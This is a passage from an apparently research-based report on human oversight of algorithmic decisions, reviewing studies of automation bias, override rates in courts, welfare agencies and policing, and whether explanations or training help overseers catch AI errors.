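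Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the generic AI, their preference for women turned into a preference for men, and they discriminated against Italians. They were just as likely to follow its recommendations as other participants were to follow the fair AI's. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the bias over nationality. The participants therefore passed on the generic AI's bias despite the warning, although lawmakers expect people to correct such bias.

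Participants also tended to choose the kind of applicant they had said beforehand they preferred, and neither AI made this tendency stronger or weaker. Gaudeul and colleagues found no sign that prejudiced people used a fair system as a baseline and discriminated more precisely from there, which they had worried might happen.

In this experiment too, people both followed bad advice and rejected good advice. When the system graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by following either system throughout, but the groups with AI earned no more than the group without it.

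The European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. That is right if overseers are compared with people deciding by themselves. But the overseers probably discriminated less than the generic system would have by itself, because it would have picked the higher-graded applicant every time and they often didn't. However, they seem to have reduced its bias by following all of its advice less often, whether or not the advice was useful. An office could get the same effect by ignoring the system at random.

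Incentives may explain some of this. The researchers paid participants for picking good performers but not for treating applicants equally, which makes the test harder on overseers but is fairly realistic. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the algorithm. They also said they saw themselves as representing their employer and would put its interests before their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. Recruiters who see their role this way are unlikely to protect applicants' rights just because the law gives them the power to do so.

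HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants chose three of five job candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and their names and memberships signalled their race. Participants chose first without AI, then with suggestions that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Their choices followed the bias in the suggestions. No single choice among the four equally qualified candidates was a mistake, so the bias showed only across many shortlists.

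Green and Chen's first experiment shows how overseers can add a bias. Their algorithm did not use race, but participants responded to it differently depending on the defendant's race. When its estimate was higher than their own, participants moved about 68% of the way towards it for black defendants and 54% for white defendants. They also went above the algorithm's estimate in 30% of predictions about black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants.

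Much of this came from counting the same facts twice. The algorithm had already allowed for previous arrests and convictions, but participants saw them in the profile and raised the estimate again. Black defendants in the sample had longer records on average, so the double counting affected them more. Once the researchers controlled for records and other details, race had no significant effect on how far people departed from the algorithm's estimate. The practical harm may also have been small. Where the algorithm's estimate was higher than people's own, seeing it raised predictions by 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Seeing the algorithm's estimates also improved the accuracy of people's predictions by about the same proportion for both groups.

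These three experiments give clearer evidence that overseers passed on a system's bias than that they added bias themselves. None shows people recognising a system's bias and removing it while keeping the rest of its advice.

### Do the findings hold for current language models?

Most of these experiments used simple predictions, such as a percentage or a label. Language models write paragraphs, give reasons and answer questions, so overseers may treat them differently. The shortfall in the newer analysis, which covers only generative AI, is evidence that better technology has not solved the problem. *Confirmation bias* points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, which had given some reason to think the problem was fading.

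That analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so most of the models in it are older than those agencies can buy today. If relative skill matters as much as the 2024 results suggest, oversight should become less useful as models improve, because the overseer will be less skilled than the model on more tasks. Nobody has tested this prediction by giving the same overseers a series of progressively better models.

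Some of the findings don't depend on how good the models are. The doctors in the study by Vinas and colleagues never dealt with a real AI, and the Washington researchers simulated theirs to control its bias. These experiments measured how people respond to advice they believe comes from AI. Their responses could change as people get used to chatbots. For example, someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a court case may read the next answer more carefully.

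An article in The Parliament Magazine said that millions of users had easily spotted factual errors in ChatGPT's answers, and counted this as a success for oversight. Users probably do catch many errors, especially on subjects they know well. But people can only report the errors they notice, and without a count of the ones they missed, we can't calculate what share they catch.

Language models, unlike risk scores, can also generate arguments for a wrong answer. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave AI explanations to medical students in a randomised trial with 111 participants. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct ones didn't significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. As beginners, the students had little knowledge to check the explanations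 against. Experienced doctors might notice the flaws in a misleading explanation, though the doctors in the label experiments mostly didn't use the evidence in front of them.

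## What have courts, police and welfare agencies done with the power to override?

Officials override algorithms far more often in some places than in others. The typical Kentucky judge rejected most recommendations to release people without money bail, while staff in Polish job centres changed fewer than one in 100 of the computer's classifications. Neither figure shows whether officials overrode the right outputs. Researchers could check this in a few places where a faulty database or an arithmetic error had produced the wrong recommendation.

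### Kentucky judges and money bail

Kentucky has used some kind of algorithm in pretrial release decisions since the 1970s, and in June 2011 it began requiring judges to consider one. The tool rated a defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high. The new policy also advised judges not to demand money bail from anyone rated low or moderate. Judges still made the final decision, and according to The Intercept (2020) they faced no penalty for ignoring the advice.

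Judges mostly ignored the policy. The American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, reports that the median judge released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The policy had more effect at first. Megan Stevenson, a law professor who studied it, found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. More than half of that gain had disappeared by early 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," she told The Intercept.

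The policy could have changed decisions because judges learned from the risk rating or because they responded to the recommendation that came with it. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could separate the two because Kentucky judges could already see the ratings before June 2011, but without a recommendation. If judges used the tool only to predict how defendants would behave, adding a recommendation to a rating they already had should not have changed their decisions.

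Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which got the new recommendation, with high-risk cases, which did not. Decisions to set no money bail rose by about 50% in the first group. Some of the rise may have come from judges who had never looked at the ratings until the policy made them. To estimate how often that happened, she examined decisions at the line between low and moderate risk, where the rating changes but the recommendation does not. These suggested that judges had already been using the ratings in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, she estimated the effect of the recommendation itself at 30–40% for cases close to the high-risk cut-off.

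She also looked at people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors. Judges could see without a rating that these people were low-risk, yet lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

A 50% increase is consistent with judges ignoring most of the advice. If a judge went from following it in 24% of cases to 36%, that would be a 50% increase, but she would still be rejecting nearly two-thirds of the recommendations.

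Albright thinks the recommendation influenced judges because following it let them share the blame with whoever designed it if a released defendant committed a crime. Her results also fit a simpler explanation, that some judges took the recommendation as a statement of what the state wanted them to do. Either way, many judges changed their decisions without learning anything new about the defendant.

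The leniency did not benefit black and white defendants equally. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, studied 383,080 initial bond decisions from 2009 to 2013 and found that the gap between the two groups grew after the policy. Judges in whiter counties followed the lenient advice more often, which would widen the statewide gap even if every judge treated black and white defendants alike. But judges also overrode low and moderate ratings more often when the defendant was black. A county's overall override rate would not show this difference.

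### Virginia judges and young offenders

Virginia adopted risk scores for sentencing statewide in 2002. For nonviolent felonies, a score below a cut-off leads to a recommendation to divert the offender from jail or prison. For sex offences, a high score raises the top of the recommended sentencing range. Judges can depart from the recommendation in both cases.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people just on either side of the risk-score cut-offs, who should be alike apart from the recommendation. Nonviolent offenders who barely qualified for a diversion recommendation were six percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So the score influenced judges, but they diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion.

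Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect by comparing defendants who were eligible for scoring with those who weren't, before and after the courts adopted the tool. Judges locked up about as many nonviolent offenders as before, but gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. If the score had helped judges pick out the people most likely to reoffend, crime should have fallen. The researchers found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the score less over time.

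Part of the reason was how judges treated young defendants. Age is one of the best predictors of crime, so young defendants get high scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. After Virginia adopted the tool, young defendants became four percentage points more likely to be locked up, relative to older ones, and their sentences grew by 12%. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the increases were 15 points and 53%.

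These overrides are hard to classify as either corrected errors or spoiled correct outputs. A 20-year-old's score may well have been accurate in rating him more likely to reoffend. A judge who was lenient with him may have accepted the score but thought that young people deserve less punishment. Much of what looks like judges failing to use a good prediction could therefore be judges pursuing a different aim. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier research exaggerated judges' prediction errors for this reason.

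They also considered whether prison had made high-risk people more likely to reoffend and so cancelled out the benefit, but they found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. A weak score is a more plausible explanation for the missing benefit. Even the best model the researchers could build explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, although it separated many higher-risk people from lower-risk ones. Judges who ignored Virginia's score may not have lost much by doing so.

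Racial gaps did not measurably change across the state, though the estimates can't rule out a moderate increase in sentence length for black defendants. The gap grew in the courts where judges responded most to the score. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more likely to be lenient with a high-scoring white defendant than with a black defendant with the same score. As in Kentucky, judges used their discretion to treat some people more leniently, and race affected who benefited.

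### Overriding scores that were wrong

The Kentucky and Virginia studies show how often judges departed from a recommendation, but not whether they could recognise a faulty one. There is some evidence on this from Maryland, where people miscalculated some of the sentences that the guidelines recommended. Albright describes a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which found that these mistakes changed the sentences judges gave. But *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, and were more likely to follow ones that were too low for violent offenders.

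De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a similar accident with Allegheny County's screening tool. One model estimates each child's risk of being removed from home, and another estimates the risk of another call to the hotline. The call worker sees the highest score for any child in the family, on a scale from 1 to 20. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the software labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", but the worker can still close it if a supervisor approves.

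After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, a fault made some database queries return zeros, so a parent's past contact with the authorities might not count towards the score. Some information about families also changed as cases developed. The researchers later calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores workers had seen. Their data included 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017 in which the worker had a real choice. Most of the scores shown were right or nearly right, but some were far too low or too high.

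Workers did not ignore the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it arrived, but chose different ones. Among calls that should have carried the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. Yet they did not follow it blindly either:

| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Score of 11–15 shown, true score higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 shown, true score the same or lower | About 30% |
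| All calls labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Calls labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |

Workers did impressively well when scores were too low. If a family should have had the mandatory label, workers were about as likely to investigate whatever score appeared on the screen, even when it was more than 12 points too low. The investigators who visited the families mostly agreed with the workers. Among families with a score of 11–15, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and 15% of the others. Nobody visited the families whose calls were closed, so the study can't show how many at-risk children the workers missed.

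Workers did much worse with scores that were too high. They overrode 43% of the mistaken mandatory labels and 34% of all mandatory labels, so they picked out the mistakes only slightly better than chance. This is weaker evidence of poor judgment than it seems, because the "true" score was only what the software should have calculated. The county expected workers to consider other things too, such as what the caller had said and whether somebody had recently visited the family.

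The workers seem to have corrected individual cases without realising that the tool had a general fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that workers might have detected it if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score. Someone who could see many cases would still have been needed to fix it.

### What made this possible in Allegheny County?

The most likely reason is that workers had another source of information. They heard the call, and they had the time and access to search the county's records themselves. When the tool wrongly counted a parent's past cases as zero, they could still see those cases in the records. An agency that replaced the records with a summary produced by the same software would remove this protection, because the summary would contain the same errors.

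The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, just as Bainbridge's operators had once run their plants by hand. De-Arteaga and colleagues don't know whether workers hired after 2016 would do as well, and how far anyone should rely on this result today depends heavily on the answer. They also can't say how much each condition contributed, because the county introduced the tool everywhere at once and they could only study the results afterwards.

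The workers' discretion does not seem to have disadvantaged black families. Among children in reported families, workers investigated a slightly smaller share of black children and a slightly larger share of white children after the tool was introduced. A later study of the county, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), compared the workers' decisions with the algorithm's alone. The gap between the shares of black and white children investigated would have been 20% if the county had followed the score every time, and the workers reduced it to 9%. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges' overrides widened the gap. The workers' smaller gap is good evidence against the view that discretion always makes unequal treatment worse, though it does not necessarily mean their decisions were more accurate.

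### Staff who almost never disagree

From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the category. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that staff did so in 0.58% of cases. The government scrapped the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against its legal basis.

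Officials using two Spanish risk assessment tools rarely departed from their ratings. Prison staff in Catalonia disagreed with RisCanvi, which rates prisoners' risk of violence and reoffending, in 3.2% of cases, according to the research group AlgorithmWatch in 2021. Spanish police use VioGén to rate the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. The Eticas Foundation's external audit of 2022 found that officers kept the rating in about 95% of cases. Officers could raise the rating but not lower it.

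An override rate is a poor measure of oversight by itself, but it puts an upper limit on how many errors staff can have corrected. If the Polish software put 10% of people in the wrong category, staff who changed 0.58% of the results corrected at most about 6% of the errors. At the same error rate, the limit would be 32% for RisCanvi. For VioGén, it would be 50% if the software rated 10% of women too low. A very low override rate therefore can't prove that oversight failed without independent evidence that the software was often wrong.

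The rates also miss any influence that staff had before the software gave its result. A Polish adviser asking a jobseeker the questions could explain one in a way that led to a different answer and a better category. A Spanish officer fills in the form that VioGén uses to calculate its rating. In both cases, staff may have exercised judgment that a log of overrides would not record.

Courts have begun to treat some decisions as automated even when a human signs off on them. In the *SCHUFA* case in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered a German credit agency whose scores banks used when deciding on loans. The German court that referred the case had noted that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The EU court held that producing the score can itself count as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An agency whose reviewers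 almost never override its algorithm may therefore still fall under the ban on automated decisions.

In a more recent commentary, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that time pressure and productivity targets lead to this kind of agreement by turning review into routine acceptance. He reports that people in his own research came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors. His account is a plausible explanation of the Polish and Spanish figures, but he offers no records from a government office to test it.

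### Police officers and false face matches

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a police watchlist. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray observed six of the Metropolitan Police's trials for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). When the software reported a match, officers compared the two images and decided whether to stop the person.

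Of the 42 matches that Fussey and Murray could analyse, officers rejected 16 as not credible and accepted 26. They lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Identity checks showed that the software had been right about eight and wrong about 14.

Nobody knows how many of the 16 rejected matches were wrong, because officers let those people walk on. At best, all 16 were wrong, in which case officers caught 16 of 30 errors, or 53%, and spared 16 people a needless stop. Nearly two-thirds of the people they did stop were the wrong ones. Fussey and Murray thought officers tended to presume that a match justified a stop.

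The Metropolitan Police has since reported far fewer false alerts, so these figures are a poor guide to how accurate its software is now. They are still useful evidence about the officers. If false matches are now rare, officers get less practice at rejecting them, and the experiments on rare targets suggest that they may miss a larger share of those that occur.

In the United States, the best-known case is that of Robert Williams, the Detroit man whose arrest Green describes. Police arrested him in January 2020 over the theft of watches from a shop, and his was the country's first publicly known wrongful arrest caused by a false face match. The officers did use a photo line-up as a second check, but the person who picked out Williams was a security contractor who had not seen the theft and had only watched the same poor video. Software that searches for the most similar face will often find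 someone who looks like the thief, so a witness who then picks that face adds little further evidence.

Several other wrongful arrests have come to light since. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face match, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. They need independent evidence that links the person to the crime. This rule is more promising than telling officers to look harder at the photographs, because it makes them obtain information that the software didn't have.

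### Why did the same power lead to such different results?

| Setting | What the tool advised or reported | How often staff departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail | Set no money bail | 63% (median judge) |
| Virginia sentencing | Divert from jail or prison | About 60% (median judge) |
| London facial recognition | This person is on the watchlist | 38% |
| Allegheny County | Investigate this family | 34% |
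| Spain, VioGén | Level of danger to the woman | About 5% |
| Catalonia, RisCanvi | Prisoner's level of risk | 3.2% |
| Poland | Jobseeker's category | 0.58% |

Lack of time can't explain the differences by itself. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure made people rely too much on automated advice. Yet bail judges, who are among the most rushed people in the table, departed from the advice most often. The pretrial hearings that Esthappan (2025) studied in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* often last less than five minutes. A judge in a hurry may do what she did before the tool arrived. The three categories were probably new to the Polish advisers, so they would have had no earlier habit to return to.

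The information that staff could use distinguishes the cases better. Allegheny's workers had the call and the records, and Detroit's new rule requires officers to look for evidence beyond the match. Polish advisers met jobseekers in person, but Panoptykon found that staff lacked the time to consider the result, and some assumed that the computer was objective.

Agencies can also make one kind of override harder than another. An Allegheny worker who wanted to close a case with a mandatory label needed a supervisor's approval, and a Spanish officer could not lower a rating at all. Such rules may be sensible where a missed danger can be fatal, but they leave the software's false alarms largely uncorrected.

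Blame seems to work in the same way. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have. A judge who thinks like this will override advice to release people more readily than advice to detain them, whatever the evidence in the case. She may also become more lenient if she can point to a tool's advice to defend her decision. That could explain why sentences fell overall after Virginia introduced risk scores for sex offenders, even though the scores were meant to lengthen the sentences of the riskiest. Similarly, Albright cites Hausman (2024), who found that US immigration authorities released half as many people after their software stopped recommending release, though the software's risk predictions changed at the same time.

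Maryland's judges don't fit this account so well, because they discounted recommendations that were mistakenly harsh. The Allegheny results do fit it. Workers were much better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high, and harm to a child after a worker closes the case is the kind of error likely to become public. But the software fault could also explain these results, because false zeros would mostly have made scores too low, and workers could see the missing history in the records. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to compare low and high scores that were equally easy to check.

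## Do explanations help people supervise an algorithm?

Allegheny's call workers could correct faulty scores partly because they could look up a family's records themselves. Many overseers have no comparable information to check an output against, so designers often give them an explanation instead. In theory, people who can see why a system gave an output will follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which would raise the detection rate without raising the false override rate. Article 14 seems to rely on this theory when it requires that overseers can correctly interpret outputs.

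Overseers also think explanations would help. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, then asked what would have helped. Insight into how the AI made its decisions was one of four needs the experts raised. But people can want an explanation and feel better for having it without catching more errors.

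### Four kinds of explanation

Suppose a caseworker sees a score of 18 out of 20 for the family with the untidy kitchen. The software could explain the score by highlighting the facts that raised it most, such as three earlier calls and an old neglect case against the father. It could show the weights in its formula, say four points for each earlier call and six for a parent's past case, so that she can add up the 18 points herself. It could describe three families with similar records, including two from which the authorities removed a child. Or a language model could write a paragraph arguing that the repeated calls and the father's history suggest continuing neglect.

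Now suppose the neglect case belongs to another man with the same name. The highlights, the weights and the paragraph all mention the case, so the caseworker could open the file and notice the wrong date of birth. The similar families would not help, because the software picked them to match the false record. Suppose instead that the records are correct but the formula gives too much weight to old complaints. All four explanations could then describe the calculation accurately, and she still could not easily tell that the score is too high.

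### Experiments that went against the theory

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested the effect of showing people a model's weights. They ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model. Everybody saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the weights, such as the $350,000 the model added for each bathroom.

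In the first experiment, participants who saw a two-feature model and its weights were the best at guessing what it would predict, so they had understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without weights, although both groups would have done better by copying their model's predictions.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, which made the model's price far too high. Participants who could see the weights stayed closer to that price than participants who couldn't. The same happened in the second experiment, which used prices typical of the whole United States. An apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms produced no clear difference on this measure in either experiment. The harm may therefore be limited to glaring mistakes, which should be the easiest for an overseer to find.

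The other two experiments suggest why. In the third, participants priced every apartment before they saw the model (a form of cognitive forcing), and seeing its weights no longer made any difference. In the fourth, seeing the weights did harm again, but the harm essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

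Other researchers had reported that explanations improved decisions, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people using it. In that situation, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if they check nothing. Suppose an AI gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right, and an explanation persuades people to accept ten more of its answers regardless of whether they are correct. On average, eight of those people's answers change from wrong to right and two change from right to wrong.

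Bansal and colleagues removed this advantage by choosing questions on which the AI did about as well as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

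People and AI together did better than either alone on all three tasks, which involved beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions. But adding explanations didn't improve accuracy over showing only the AI's confidence. For beer reviews, accuracy was 89% when people saw only the AI's confidence and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. Explanations of the AI's chosen answer tended to help when the AI was right. When it was wrong, these explanations made people less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions, but about five percentage points more accurate on the book reviews. The researchers suggest that the AI's mistakes about books were easy to spot, so participants may have learned to rely on it less.

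Participants still liked the better explanations. On beer reviews, 70% said the AI's help was useful when it came with highlights chosen by a person, compared with 57% when they saw only its confidence, though they were no more accurate with the highlights.

Professionals did no better in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), which asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictitious patients. Five experts had rated each drug for each patient as poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1). Without advice, the clinicians scored 0.357 on average. The table shows their scores with advice that the researchers had deliberately made right or wrong.

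| Explanation | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| A sentence with no useful content | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules from experts | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong advice explained by the patient's features led to the lowest score, 0.262, and was the only combination significantly worse than no advice. But wrong advice without an explanation also lowered the score, to 0.298, and the difference between the two could be due to chance, so the result doesn't show that the features made the advice more harmful. It is safer to conclude that none of the explanations reliably protected clinicians from bad advice. The researchers also labelled every recommendation as coming from a different model, so the clinicians couldn't learn how far to trust any one of them.

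### Do written reasons from language models work better?

Language models can put an explanation in ordinary prose, which should at least be easier to read than a list of weights. But in the trial with medical students, misleading AI explanations lowered accuracy.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 320 people. Participants read a few facts about a student or an adult and predicted whether the student would pass a course or the adult earned above a certain amount. They all saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was right about 70% of the time. Three-quarters of them also saw the model's explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

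The reasons made no significant difference to accuracy, whatever their style, but they made people follow the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The researchers had expected the most persuasive reasons to reduce accuracy and didn't find this. However, an exploratory analysis suggested that such reasons may have made it harder to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, ran a preregistered experiment in which 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs with technical details. Written explanations made participants' decisions more accurate because they followed all of the AI's advice more often, and 75% of it was correct. They did not get better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs and the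 details separately. They followed its advice more when the two conclusions agreed, even though the researchers had designed the experiment so that agreement did not indicate whether the advice was correct. When the two disagreed, participants' decisions did not change.

Two smaller studies from 2026 are consistent with this. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people working alone answered 37.0% of difficult questions correctly. They answered 49.8% correctly after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (2026), Chu, Chen and colleagues gave 22 doctors a conversational AI that explained its diagnoses in four formats. The doctors trusted highlighted text most, although the researchers had predicted they would trust it least. The format had no significant effect on accuracy,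 but accuracy was above 95% even when the AI was less reliable, so no format could have helped much. Every doctor saw an explanation, so the study can't show whether having one is better than having none.

Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis which found that AI advice improved people's performance and that adding explanations did not improve it further. In signal detection terms, most of these explanations seem to have changed how willing people were to override the algorithm rather than how well they recognised its errors.

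### Explanations that make checking cheap

The best evidence that explanations help comes from experiments in which people solved mazes with an AI's assistance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people who accept an AI's wrong answers have often chosen not to make the effort of checking them. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, many people will do neither and trust the AI. An explanation should help when it makes checking much easier than doing the task.

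In five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route drawn on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. On small and medium mazes, the drawn route didn't change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On large ones, which took much longer to solve, people with the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall. A route written out in words ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation, presumably because following it was tedious.

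To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose that the AI is wrong one time in five and that a participant minds a wrong answer as much as 200 seconds of extra work. Trusting the AI is then as bad for her, on average, as 40 seconds of extra work. Solving a large maze herself takes 60 seconds, and checking a drawn route takes ten. If she finds a mistake, she still has to solve the maze, so checking takes 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 22 seconds on average.

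| Situation | Trust the AI | Solve it alone | Check the explanation | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze, drawn route | 40 | 5 | 6 | Solve |
| Large maze, no explanation | 40 | 60 | – | Trust |
| Large maze, drawn route | 40 | 60 | 22 | Check |
| Large maze, written route | 40 | 60 | 62 | Trust |
| Large maze, no explanation, right answer worth twice as much | 80 | 60 | – | Solve |
| Large maze, drawn route, AI wrong once in 100 | 2 | 60 | 10.6 | Trust |

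The first four rows match what Vasconcelos and colleagues found. The fifth fits their finding that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one. They did not test the last row because their AI's accuracy stayed the same. If that row is right, overseers won't read even a very good explanation once errors are rare, unless they have some other reason to look at it.

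Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer at a glance. But if it classifies a film review as positive and highlights the opening praise for the special effects, the reader can't confirm the answer from the highlight. The highlight may show exactly what led the AI to its answer, but the reviewer could still end by calling the film terrible. On this view, it matters little for a single decision whether an explanation faithfully describes the AI's reasoning.

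The benefit of verification can be large. If an AI is right with probability *a*, and an overseer who always recognises its errors solves a share *p* of those cases herself, their joint accuracy is

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *p*.

If a person and an AI are each right 80% of the time, and the person can recognize and discard the AI's mistakes, she gets 96% right with its help. In Fok and Weld's own example, even an AI that is right only 10% of the time raises her accuracy from 80% to 82%.

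Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In the five where it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three they did just as well without the explanation. The pattern is striking but rests on only five favourable results. Fok and Weld also did the sorting themselves, and it is easier to conclude that an explanation let people check the answer when you know that it helped.

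### Where the prediction holds and where it fails

Together, the two arguments predict that explanations will help when checking them shows whether the AI is right, takes much less effort than doing the task, and seems worth that effort. This fits the successes with large mazes and factual questions, and most of the failures. Checking a written argument about a logic question means redoing much of the reasoning. People can't verify a forecast about a student or a defendant from the facts that went into it, because the outcome also depends on things that neither they nor the AI know.

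The apartment results fit this pattern less well. Anyone who saw that the model added $350,000 for each bathroom could have worked out in seconds that it would overprice an apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom. People mostly didn't, so making an error easy to check is not enough if nothing prompts people to check. When the message did prompt them, those who could see the weights corrected the price no better than those who couldn't. The medium mazes are another exception, because the drawn route didn't help there, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to.

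The maze results also depend on every wrong suggestion having come with a visibly impossible route. In the most extreme version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. A real system could mark its mistakes this clearly only if it could detect them, and then it would be better to correct them. The reasons given for a wrong risk score usually look much like those given for a right one.

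### What a rule on interpretable outputs can expect

Article 14's assumption that interpretation tools help overseers understand what an output means is reasonable. The apartment experiments support it, at least for a very simple model, because people who saw the model's two weights could predict its answers best. But they also show that people can understand a model better and still correct it less.

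Regulators can also expect explanations to help an overseer find mistakes that she can check against the records. If the screen names the father's neglect case and links to the file, the caseworker can find out within a minute that it concerns another man. She may still skip the check if the records are nearly always right, so the software should flag records that don't match well. But she can't learn from any explanation whether the authorities will remove the child within two years, so regulators expect too much if they count on explanations to reveal errors in that prediction.

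Explanations can still help developers and auditors find faults in a model, as Fok and Weld point out, and a family that wants to challenge a decision needs to know the reasons for it. For oversight of single decisions, though, a regulator should ask the provider which mistakes staff can confirm using its explanations, and how long that takes compared with deciding the case from scratch. If the provider can't name any, the explanations will probably just make staff agree with the system more often.

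## Do training, warnings, a first opinion or a second reviewer make oversight better?

Besides giving overseers explanations to check, agencies can train them, warn them about automation bias, make them record an answer before they see the algorithm's, or have a second person repeat the check. Article 14 relies on two of these remedies. It calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias and requires two people to confirm a biometric match.

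### Training and general warnings

People who know how a system can fail should be more likely to look for failures. The first tests of this idea came from aviation, where researchers first described automation bias, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) gave students a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors (following a wrong instruction) but not omission errors (missing a problem the aid didn't flag). This may be because a trained person can check an instruction but has nothing to check when an alarm fails to sound. If so, training would help a caseworker who approves scores more than an operator who waits for an autonomous vehicle to go wrong.

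Professional pilots did not show even this partial benefit. In *Aircrews and Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (2001) found that neither training nor on-screen prompts to verify the automation had an effect on aircrews. In their review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. But the students' results suggest that training can sometimes reduce it.

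*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) suggests why a warning might fail even if people believe it. Its model sets effort against accuracy, much like the argument behind the maze experiments. In simple terms, an overseer will solve the case herself only if

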